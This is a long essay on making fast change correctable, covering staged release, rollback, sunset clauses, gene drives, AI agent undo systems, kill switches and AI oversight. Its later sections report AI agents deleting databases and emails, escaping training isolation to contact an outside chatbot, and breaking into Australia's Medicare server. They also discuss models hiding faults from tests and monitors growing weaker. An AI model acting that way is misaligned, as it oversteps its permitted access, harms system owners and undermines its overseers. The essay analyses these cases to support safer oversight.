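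Suppose the boilers in a country's factories kill 20 workers a year. A new design has an 80 per cent chance of killing only 10 a year. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is worse and kills 40 in its first year, after which the factories go back to the old boilers. Over ten years the old design kills 200 people. Trying the new one kills, on average,

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (40 + 180) = 124

A government that forbids the trial therefore causes 76 more deaths than one that allows it, and nobody will ever blame it for them, because they look like the deaths that the old technology usually causes. But if the first year could kill more than 420 people, the trial would cause more deaths than it prevented. Wildavsky's argument therefore needs some version of Goodin's requirement that errors be small, although "small" here means small compared with the dangers that people already live with.

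Precautions can go wrong too. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, point out that each new safety device in a nuclear plant interacts with other parts of the plant, sometimes creating new dangers. Nobody fully knows what effects a device will have when an engineer adds it, so people have to be able to correct mistakes in safety measures as well.

Wildavsky accepted the need for some precautions. He distinguished anticipation, preventing harm before it happens, from resilience, the capacity to recover afterwards, and he admitted that a society relying only on resilience would overload its ability to respond. He wanted to guard against the most likely or most dangerous threats and deal with the rest as they came. In energy policy he favoured a variety of sources, and he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry. Such a limit would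 restrict reach, like the cap on damp insulation.

Anticipation works only for people who know a great deal. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*, they need to know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and what would prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires less foresight, but it requires large reserves of wealth, knowledge and organisation that people can use on problems they didn't foresee. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of *Searching for Safety* and several other books, Short (1990) reports that Wildavsky preferred resilience unless people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it.

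This rule is bad advice for dangers that people understand poorly and could not recover from, because it has them rely on resilience, which is useless if nobody is left able to recover. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had accepted that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. If people don't know enough to anticipate them, they can still limit how far the harm could spread, or avoid whatever creates the danger.

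Short also objects that scientists discover many hazards through research and careful monitoring rather than through trials, and that much of the improvement in public health came from such discoveries. Short's other objection is that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society but says little about who gets which. In the boiler example, the 40 workers who die in a bad first year are not the people whom a better design would have saved, and the prospect of fewer deaths on average gives their families little reason to accept the trial.

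### What regulators did

Morone and Woodhouse looked at how regulators had dealt with such risks in practice and found that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they expected. They had assumed, much as Goodin did, that it would not work for toxic chemicals, because the harm could be severe and the evidence slow to arrive. Gathering persuasive evidence against DDT took some 25 years, which slowed learning but did not prevent it. Farmers and regulators eventually moved to chemicals that broke down faster, and by the 1980s people's exposure through food was a small fraction of the official limits.

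They also concluded that the United States had so far avoided catastrophe, by which they meant roughly thousands of deaths a year from one technology. Asbestos deaths are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, has killed about 2,500 Americans a year since the late 1990s, mostly because of fibres they breathed in decades earlier. Regulators did learn from asbestos, but too late to prevent these deaths.

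Morone and Woodhouse say that for trial and error to work well, the effects of errors must be bearable and people must get understandable feedback reasonably soon. When a problem doesn't meet these conditions, they think regulators should change the problem until it does, rather than give up on trial and error. The best example in their book is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another.

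In the mid-1970s many people feared that altered bacteria would escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all the others. Scientists had to work behind physical barriers and use organisms that were very unlikely to survive outside. They also tested some of the worst possibilities. As the results came in, the institutes relaxed the rules step by step and eventually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

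Nobody could have recalled an escaped microbe once it was spreading through the population, so instead of relying on reversibility, the regulators first made sure, as far as they could, that an error would stay in the laboratory, and then learned from experience. They were able to start with tight restrictions and loosen them as they learned, without stopping the research as a whole. But since no experiment caused any known harm, we can't tell from this case whether the barriers would have held against a dangerous organism.

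### When the next error may be the last trial

Some organisations cannot rely on learning from accidents, because the next error may leave them no chance to try again. In 1991 the political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described several, including American air traffic control, an electricity company and the crews of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, describes them as complex systems that worked under time pressure, used different lines of authority in normal, busy and emergency periods, and at their best made almost no errors.

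They manage this partly by correcting errors before those errors cause accidents. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm tell of a seaman on one of the carriers who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the planes that were in the air to land bases until they found the tool, and officers commended the seaman at a ceremony the next day. People can correct a small error like a lost tool within hours, but a destroyed engine may kill the pilot. The crew's safety therefore depended on finding the error quickly and on the seaman having no reason to hide it.

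Morone and Woodhouse doubt that regulators of new technologies can copy this. They regard air traffic control as a rare case in which people have nearly complete information and know the limited number of ways things can go wrong. Controllers know that two aircraft on the same course at the same height will collide, so they can treat a loss of distance between aircraft as an error. With a new technology, nobody yet knows which small irregularities are early signs of an accident. The organisations La Porte and Consolini studied also had years of practice with equipment they understood, and they could get much of that practice only because their early errors were survivable.

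### A joint condition

The requirements in this dispute fit together. People can correct an error if

- they can survive the harm it does before the remedy takes effect,
- somebody detects it and traces it to its cause in time, and
- somebody has a remedy and is able and willing to carry it out.

"In time" can have a fairly exact meaning. Let *L* be the correction time, and let *H* be the time until the harm grows beyond what people can survive or repair. Let *E* be the time until entrenchment puts the remedy out of reach. Correction then requires

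*L* < *H* and *L* < *E*

Take the damp insulation again, which starts in 500 houses and doubles every two months. Suppose local firms can dry out at most 8,000 houses before families begin to lose their homes. The number of damp houses reaches 8,000 after four doublings, so *H* is 8 months. Suppose also that the building authority can withdraw its approval only during the first 10 months, after which the manufacturers have a legal right to go on selling. If correction takes 12 months, the authority misses both deadlines. It could change the outcome in several ways:

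| What the authority changes | *L* | *H* | *E* | Correction in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 8 months | 10 months | No |
| It can withdraw approval for 20 months | 12 months | 8 months | 20 months | No |
| The number doubles every 4 months instead of 2 | 12 months | 16 months | 10 months | No |
| It allows no more than 2,000 houses | 12 months | Never | 10 months | No |
| It caps the number and can withdraw approval for 20 months | 12 months | Never | 20 months | Yes |
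| It puts sensors in the walls | 2 months | 8 months | 10 months | Yes |

In this example, reversibility, slowness or smallness is not enough on its own, because each moves only one of the two deadlines. Faster detection is enough on its own because it shortens the time that both deadlines must exceed. With other numbers, a single measure might be enough. For example, if the authority could already withdraw approval for 20 months, a slower spread would solve the problem without a cap. The most important property is therefore the one that moves the deadline the authority would otherwise miss.

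The example leaves out the people who would have to act. If the official who approved the insulation refuses to admit a mistake, *L* may have no upper limit, and changing the other two numbers will not help unless somebody else can take over the decision.

Slowness mostly helps people survive the harm, because less of it builds up before anybody responds and people have more time to adapt. It can also help reformers tell which change caused a problem, if they use the time to finish one change before starting the next. But during a slow change, more people may come to depend on an arrangement before its faults appear.

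A small reach limits the harm more directly, leaves other places unaffected for comparison, and usually makes a remedy cheaper. It can also determine whether a safeguard works at all. Morone and Woodhouse describe how American engineers at first relied on a strong building around each reactor to contain even a severe accident. Larger reactors had more radioactive material to release, and engineers could no longer be sure that the building would hold. After 1966 they concentrated on preventing the core from melting.

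Reversibility lets people undo an error, and it can also help them find the cause. A doctor who suspects that a drug has given a patient a rash can stop the drug and see whether the rash clears. If it does, and the rash was mild, the doctor may restart the drug to see whether the rash returns. This test works only if the drug's effect wears off after the patient stops taking it. Reversibility also makes harm easier to survive, but only to the extent that people can repair it.

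None of the three properties does much to make people notice an error. A fault like the one that began the Three Mile Island accident had already appeared at another American reactor, Davis-Besse. The regulator had received information about it, but it went unnoticed among the thousands of reports of minor mishaps that arrived every year. After the accident, the nuclear industry set up an institute to collect and analyse such reports and share the findings with other plants.

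## Methods of making fast change reversible and contained

Software companies have more practice than almost anyone at changing things quickly and undoing the changes. A large website may release new code hundreds of times a day. Its engineers can't prevent every fault at that pace, so they try to notice faults early, expose few users to them, and restore the previous version within minutes.

### Staged release and rollback

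In a staged release, engineers give a new version to perhaps 1 per cent of users and compare their error rate with everyone else's. If the rates match, they extend the release to 5 per cent, then 25, then everyone. The comparison helps engineers both detect errors and identify their cause, because a network failure raises the rate in both groups, while a fault in the new version raises it only among the users who have that version.

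Suppose an online shop handles a million payments an hour, and a new version of its software makes one payment in 50 fail. Engineers take half an hour to notice the fault and withdraw the new version. In that time 10,000 payments fail if every customer has the new version, but only 100 fail if 1 per cent of customers have it. If a program also watches the failure rate and restores the old version after three minutes, the number falls to 10. Ten failures in 500 payments are easy to notice when the normal rate is one in 1,000. A fault that affects one payment in 100,000 would, like a medicine's rare side effect, show up only at a later stage, when more customers have the new version.

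Staged release slows an update somewhat, and the company has to run two versions side by side. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. For example, a program that detects crashes would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o. CrowdStrike adopted staged release for one type of file only after a file of that type crashed 8.5 million computers.

Rollback works only while the old version can still run. If a new version merges customers' first names and surnames into one field and deletes the old fields, the old version can no longer read the names. Careful engineers therefore add the new field next to the old ones, fill in both for a few weeks, and delete the old ones last. This takes extra work and storage, but it keeps rollback possible until the old fields are deleted.

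Reversing a change can also make things worse. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers. Incoming orders triggered an obsolete function still on the eighth, which began buying and selling shares without limit. Staff acted quickly but mistakenly blamed the new code. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, they removed it from the other seven servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

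### Small batches and the DORA surveys

Engineers find a faulty change more easily if they release fewer changes at a time. Suppose one change in 50 contains a fault. A team that releases 50 changes together once a month has a 64 per cent chance of a faulty release, and may have to withdraw 49 good changes along with the bad one. A team that releases each change separately will produce just as many faults, but it knows at once which change to examine.

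The main evidence that this works comes from DORA, a research programme that is now part of Google and has surveyed software teams since 2014. *DORA 2025 faster but are we any better* (2025) lists its four best-known measures: how often a team releases, how long a change takes to reach users, how many releases fail, and how long recovery takes. DORA reported that the teams that released most often also had lower failure rates, which the article says surprised many people who had assumed that faster work would be sloppier.

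In its 2024 report, DORA sorted teams into four groups:

| Group | How often it releases | Releases that fail | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | Monthly to half-yearly | 40% | A week to a month |

The best teams do well on every measure, but the medium group released less often than the high group and had half its failure rate. The comparison is partly circular, because DORA used these same measures to form the groups. The figures are also self-reported, and teams may release often because their code is good rather than the other way round. So the surveys show that frequent release doesn't have to cause more failures, but they don't prove that a struggling team would improve by releasing more often.

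AI use has since complicated the link between speed and stability. In the 2024 survey, teams that used AI more delivered slightly less software and had less stable releases. DORA's researchers suspected that teams were releasing bigger batches because AI made code so easy to write. In the 2025 survey, according to RedMonk (2025), 90 per cent of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day. This time, teams that used AI more delivered more software, but their releases were still less stable.

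DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget (2025) that he had expected output to recover before stability, because the pressure to move faster is constant. That may be right, but it is a forecast. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) concludes that AI magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. DX's *What the 2025 DORA Report means for your AI strategy* (2025) notes that DORA dropped its four groups that year, so nobody can simply extend the table above.

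Suppose a team makes 100 releases a month and 5 fail. With AI it makes 200 and 8 per cent fail, so it now has 16 failures a month. To leave its users no worse off, it needs to repair each one in less than a third of the time it took before. AI may help it do so, but writing code faster does not by itself help anyone notice sooner that the code is wrong.

### Undo for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or changing a database. In an early proposal, *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people should check what an agent has done instead of approving each step in advance, because judging a result is often easier than reading the code that will produce it. They noted that this is reasonable only if people can undo the action or limit the damage it can do.

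One system offers two ways to undo a change to a database. A language model can write a reverse command, which the system tests on a small mock-up of the database. This lets other people keep working, but the reverse command may be wrong. Alternatively, the database can hold the change open until the user confirms it. That guarantees a clean return to the earlier state but slows the database down. Storing earlier states also takes memory and computing power.

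Nobody can unsend an email after the first moments. For actions like this, Patil and colleagues fall back on limiting what the agent is allowed to do. A user might let it read emails but not send them. Tighter limits make the agent safer but less useful.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that, at every decision, saves an agent's files and its record of what it has read and done. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point with a note about the failed attempt. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of one model, GPT-5.4, from 62.2 to 87.8 per cent.

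The researchers then removed parts of the system. The agent succeeded on 51.2 per cent of tasks when it went back without its note, and on 43.9 per cent when its files were not restored. Both rates are lower than that of an agent that could not go back at all. An agent that returns to the start without knowing what went wrong is likely to repeat the mistake, as a government might. The agents also had help detecting errors, because after each attempt a test program reported which requirement they had failed. The system restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it cannot take back a message or a payment.

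For effects outside the workspace, some systems rely on compensation, a second action that makes up for the first. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step and carries them out in reverse order if the task fails. For example, if a travel agent had booked a flight and then a train but could not find a hotel, it would cancel the train and then the flight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a similar system depends on the compensating actions existing and succeeding. An airline may refuse a refund. Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed offered any kind of rollback, and fewer still could undo effects in the outside world.

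*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, it labels 115 irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, agreed with about half, and thought most of the rest were too optimistic about reversibility.

They also tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent has changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's later work every time. A program that merged the versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph, and left the decision to a person if both had changed the same line. So even a perfect backup becomes harder to use once people start adding work to a file that contains the mistake.

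One remedy is to make the agent ask before it does anything hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded runs and found that it would have interrupted ordinary tasks about 1.6 times each. Only 119 of 770 successful tasks would have finished without a question. People asked that often may stop reading the questions.

### Backups that the agent cannot reach

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted three companies' live databases. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how each company recovered its data from a layer that the agent could not reach. In one case the agent destroyed the automatic backups along with the database, and the company recovered its data a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held. A backup stored in the same place as the original does not protect against an agent that can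 delete both. Separate storage keeps the damage from spreading, like the thick walls in Simon's building.

Kaya and colleagues also ran 22 typical mistakes against four kinds of database. The minimum backup that each supplier recommends undid every loss of protected data. In a separate experiment, small AI models worked on databases with default settings. None of the 432 trials on Cassandra, which saves a copy before it deletes or empties a table, ended in permanent loss, compared with 15 per cent of trials on MySQL and SQLite. However, the researchers' set-up had cleared a MySQL log that might have helped with recovery, and more than half of all the losses involved only a spare copy of one table.

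Restricting what the agents were allowed to do helped less. It reduced losses on six of eight kinds of database, but the reduction was clear on only two. The usual restrictions stop an agent from deleting a whole table but not from deleting the rows in it, because many ordinary tasks require deleting rows.

In at least a fifth of the trials where an agent did damage, it left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns before it could report. Even a company with excellent backups could therefore discover the loss only weeks later, perhaps after overwriting the last good copy.

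### Stopping a model that is still running

An agent's changes also can't be undone until it stops. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a researcher at Meta who saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it to stop. It continued until she shut it down from her computer, so the time she took to get there determined how soon she could intervene. By then, more than 200 emails were permanently lost.

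OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, built for the company's own research models, that connects every research job and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system breaks down. The company presented it in November 2026, along with *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of the safeguards OpenAI uses from training to release.

The switch acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI is trying to remove the 35-second delay, which occurs because computers store their permission to run a model for that long.

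The same report describes an incident that shows those seconds may be only a small part of the time a correction takes. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but the job did not stop until about two and a half hours after that. Most of the time went on deciding, so the correction would still have taken hours even if the job had stopped the moment somebody gave the order.

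OpenAI already had a rule meant to prevent such delays. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that when monitors report a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is sensible because it makes stopping the default, without requiring proof that something is wrong. If the September alert was of this kind, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

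Detection takes most of the resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches. After the September incident, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added further barriers. A halt only prevents further actions, so it stopped the agent from sending more questions but could not retrieve those already sent.

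### Published weights

OpenAI can stop its models because they run on its own computers. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anybody can then copy and run it. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the company can delete its own copy but can't monitor or shut down the others, so it has to take precautions before it publishes the weights.

Before the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model less useful to criminals. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the precaution took away about a sixth of the improvement, and the published model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

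One reason may be that a model can learn much of what a hacker needs from ordinary programming material, which no company would remove from its training data. Filtering may work better where dangerous knowledge is more self-contained. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of such text, and the filtering hardly affected their general abilities. But they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

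Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who defend computer networks. And it requires predicting what will be dangerous, the kind of prediction Collingridge thought hopeless.

Moonshot had one further chance to correct a mistake, because it released the model on 23 October but did not publish the weights until 4 November. During those twelve days it could have watched how people used the model and decided not to publish the weights. A longer delay would reveal more, but it would also give rivals more time to publish first. Like a canary release, a delay protects against faults that show up quickly in normal use, but not against those that people find only once they have the weights and plenty of time.

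### Laws that expire

Legislators can make a failed law politically easier to undo by including a sunset clause, which makes the law lapse on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, whereas opponents would otherwise need a majority to repeal it. The clause does not help legislators detect a failure. Experimental legislation also contains the change by applying a temporary law only to certain places or groups, and it requires an evaluation before anyone extends the law.

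Legislators often renew laws that have expiry dates. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in two days in 1974, after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and meant it to last six months. Successive parliaments renewed or re-enacted it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015.

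These are famous cases, so they may not be typical. Texas provides more systematic evidence. Since the late 1970s, most of its state agencies have had to close on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep them. In more than 500 reviews, the legislature has kept roughly four in five agencies, abolished fewer than one in ten outright, and merged or reorganised most of the others. Some laws do end on schedule, as the American ban on assault weapons did in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

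Sunset clauses should be judged by whether legislators look at the evidence before renewing a law. A high rate of renewal doesn't prove that the clauses fail, since legislators ought to renew laws that work. Texas employs staff to review each agency, and the legislature often changes the agencies it keeps. Britain's terrorism law came up for renewal regularly, but few politicians wanted to vote it down and risk being blamed for the next bombing.

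In 2007 France began a three-year trial of a new income supplement for low-paid workers in about a third of its *départements*. Parliament extended the scheme to the whole country in December 2008, before the evaluators had finished. The trial limited the scheme's reach for about a year but had little chance to influence the decision to expand it.

If a law expires before its results are in, legislators will renew it because they have no reason not to, but if it expires ten years later, thousands of people may depend on it. Suppose a subsidy for home insulation takes three years to evaluate, and by the fifth year builders have hired and trained crews because of it. An expiry clause is most useful if it takes effect in the fourth year. Even then, some builders won't train anybody for a scheme that may end so soon, and the legislature has to find time for a proper debate.

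### Nuclear waste that people can retrieve

France's plans for its most dangerous nuclear waste extend the same idea over generations. The national waste agency, Andra, intends to build a repository about 500 metres down in clay near the village of Bure. A 2006 law requires any deep repository to remain reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of each generation either to continue building and running the repository or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste in another way.

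Andra plans to start with a pilot phase, build the tunnels in sections over about a century, and design the tunnels and waste containers so that machines can retrieve the containers. Working in small steps limits the effects of a mistake, and sensors help people notice one. But the open shafts need ventilation, maintenance and guards. They also leave a route for water or intruders, and the long-term safety of the site depends on eventually sealing it. Reversibility therefore conflicts with containment, because the longer the shafts stay open, the longer safety depends on institutions rather than on the surrounding rock.

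The repository has not received any waste yet, but France has tried something similar with toxic chemicals. StocaMine, in a former potash mine in Alsace, opened in 1999 with a permit that required the storage to be reversible. An underground fire ended deliveries in 2002, after about 44,000 tonnes had gone in. While officials argued about what to do, the salt slowly closed in on the tunnels, making removal more dangerous even though it was still legally allowed. Workers eventually brought out a little over 2,000 tonnes, mainly waste containing mercury, and the government decided to seal in the rest.

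A repository in clay won't behave exactly like a salt mine, and Andra has planned for retrieval much more carefully. Still, the case suggests that a legal requirement needs a deadline for deciding, money set aside for the work, and occasional tests with real containers.

### Gene drives that run out

Retrieving an organism that breeds in the wild is hopeless, so geneticists have looked for a way to limit how far a genetic change can spread. An animal normally passes a given gene variant to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it, which means a few released mosquitoes could in principle change a whole species.

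In *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (2019), Charleston Noble and colleagues proposed a gene drive that eventually stops spreading. They split the drive into a chain of elements, for example three. Element C makes B spread, and B makes A spread. A carries the desired change, such as resistance to malaria. Nothing makes C spread, so if its carriers have slightly fewer young than other mosquitoes, it gradually disappears. B then stops spreading, and finally A does too.

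If C's carriers leave 10 per cent fewer surviving young, for example, the share of mosquitoes with C falls by about a tenth each generation, and after 22 generations it is less than a tenth of its starting level. A longer chain lets the change spread further before it runs out, so the designers can choose roughly how far it will go. Nobody has to enforce this limit, as officials must with a cap on housing permits.

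In the mathematical model, releasing a small number of insects relative to the local population was enough to spread the change to nearly all of it. People would have to release more insects than with an ordinary drive, and do it again in each new area, but this means each community could decide for itself.

The main technical danger is that a piece of one element could move to another and create a chain that drives itself forever. Noble and colleagues looked for genetic sequences different enough from one another to make this unlikely. But their evidence that the drive would spread only locally comes from the model, and only a release could fully test the containment. The design also limits the drive's reach without repairing damage within the area, so if the altered mosquitoes harmed a local bat population, the drive's disappearance would not restore it.

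### Whether people can take a task back

When a machine takes over a task, the usual fallback is to return the task to the people who used to do it. The machine is easy to switch off, but the fallback fails if those people have lost their skill. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this loss of skill in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

Researchers studied four centres in Poland that began using AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the screen. After its introduction, doctors used it in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients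 before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they had lost so much skill in three months. The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors in a hurry may miss more. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the rate before the doctors had AI. Since the AI was there to help, this suggests that something besides lost skill, such as the workload or a different mix of patients, lowered the rates. The researchers could not rule this out, and nobody tested whether the doctors' detection rate recovered when they stopped using AI.

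If the loss is real, a hospital that switched off a faulty system would not return to its earlier standard immediately. It could guard against this by having doctors do some examinations unaided, much as American regulators have encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. At the detection rates recorded after the AI arrived, doctors would miss adenomas in about three more patients per 100 when working unaided than when using the AI. The Polish doctors were still doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell, so a few unaided examinations a month might not be enough.

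## Whether such design could keep piecemeal reform possible in a rapid AI transition

Even if no government can slow a rapid AI transition as a whole, reformers might still be able to rely on design. They would argue that society can keep correcting AI-driven changes without slowing them all if people build those changes to be containable and reversible.

An education ministry, for example, could buy an AI tutor that a company had written in a week and put it into fifty schools within a month. The speed of development would hardly matter as long as the ministry kept its teachers and textbooks and compared pupils' results each term with those in other schools, because it could then drop the tutor by Easter if it wasn't helping.

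The thesis depends on five premises:

1. People notice errors in time.
2. They can limit how far an error spreads.
3. They can restore what the error has damaged.
4. Somebody is able and willing to reverse the change.
5. No error is so bad that nobody is left to correct it.

The ministry can check all five for one tutor, but they are harder to defend for a whole AI transition, because thousands of changes will happen at once and no public body will have chosen most of them.

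### Noticing errors in time

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health body, the agent found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password.

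Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the response, drawn from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

| What had to happen | Finished | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its own records | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The agency reads the email and confirms the flaw | 15 September | 5 |

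The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

If OpenAI had noticed the breach the same morning and everything else had taken as long as it did, the agency would still have needed 34 days to confirm the flaw. For about four weeks, the company knew about the flaw in the government's server but the government did not, and another intruder could have used it during that time.

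The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor. People should be able to learn from an error like this without much harm, and to some extent they did. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company apologised to members of parliament and described new safeguards. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government now plans a regulator that could punish AI companies for failing to report such incidents "rapidly".

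OpenAI has long argued for learning from a series of releases. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that gradually releasing more capable systems lets people experience the benefits and harms, and adapt while the stakes are still fairly low. The Medicare breach supports this up to a point, since a minor incident led to better safeguards. But the agent was not a released product, so no customer could complain about it, and OpenAI learned of the breach only by searching its own records.

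AI can speed up that kind of search. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs. A person reading one run a minute, day and night, would need about 1,900 years to read a billion, so software must have done nearly all the reading. But several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to the British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

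Wentworth (2022) raises a more general objection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. Wentworth thinks that if people can make AI safe this way, humanity will probably survive. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on cases where the method fails, for instance because nobody sees the problem.

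Suppose a model has 100 faults and its developers' tests can reveal 80 of them. After enough rounds of testing, the developers have fixed all 80, and the model passes every test but still has 20 faults. They now have less reason to look for faults than when they started. If training rewards the model for passing the tests, it may also hide some faults that the tests would otherwise have revealed.

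People are therefore most likely to notice errors that leave a record somebody has a reason to read. A break-in leaves traces on a server, for example, while an AI tutor that makes children slightly less curious leaves no record that an education ministry would think to check.

### Limiting how far an error spreads

Containment should help with errors that nobody has noticed, but Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, doubts that it is enough for AI agents. Several agents had broken out of their tests that summer and reached real systems. Verma argues that AI's capabilities have grown faster than people's ability to detect a loss of control, and that containment depends on detection.

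This is a good objection to barriers that an agent might get through, since somebody has to check that they still work. It applies less to a cap on how many places can use a system. A ministry that buys licences for only fifty schools can keep its AI tutor out of the others without knowing what is wrong with it.

A discovery is much harder to contain than a product. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the flaws are mathematical, they have always existed. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

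Nobody can revoke a discovery. Even if the companies deleted every file, the researchers would still know what they had found, and everybody else would know from the announcement that there is something to find. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so a third could probably do the same. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

Secrecy can still give people time to replace the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing it in their own systems several years from now, and have brought this forward to the first half of 2027. Suppose five other groups are each 2 per cent likely to find a weakness in any given month. The chance that none of them has found one after *n* months is

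0.98^(5*n*)

The chance that the secret has been kept is about 3 per cent after three years, but 49 per cent after seven months. The secret is equally hard to keep in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from replacing the cryptography sooner.

New cryptography protects only what people send after they install it. The companies have not said what kind of cryptography is affected. If it is encryption, anyone who recorded old messages could read them after finding the weakness, and no later correction would make them private again.

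Similar limits apply to keeping powerful AI out of dangerous hands. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons partly because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anybody can download are only months behind the best ones. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restrictions can delay access by a few months at most, and that governments should put most of their effort into defences.

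That is sound advice, but a few months can be valuable if people use them. In the cryptography case, the companies are combining the two approaches by keeping the methods secret while they and others install a defence.

### Restoring what people have lost

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any break-in or sudden jump in AI capabilities. Governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to shoot. If AI did this work instead, governments would have less reason to care what people want. Some states funded by oil revenue already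 depend less on their citizens and are less responsive to them.

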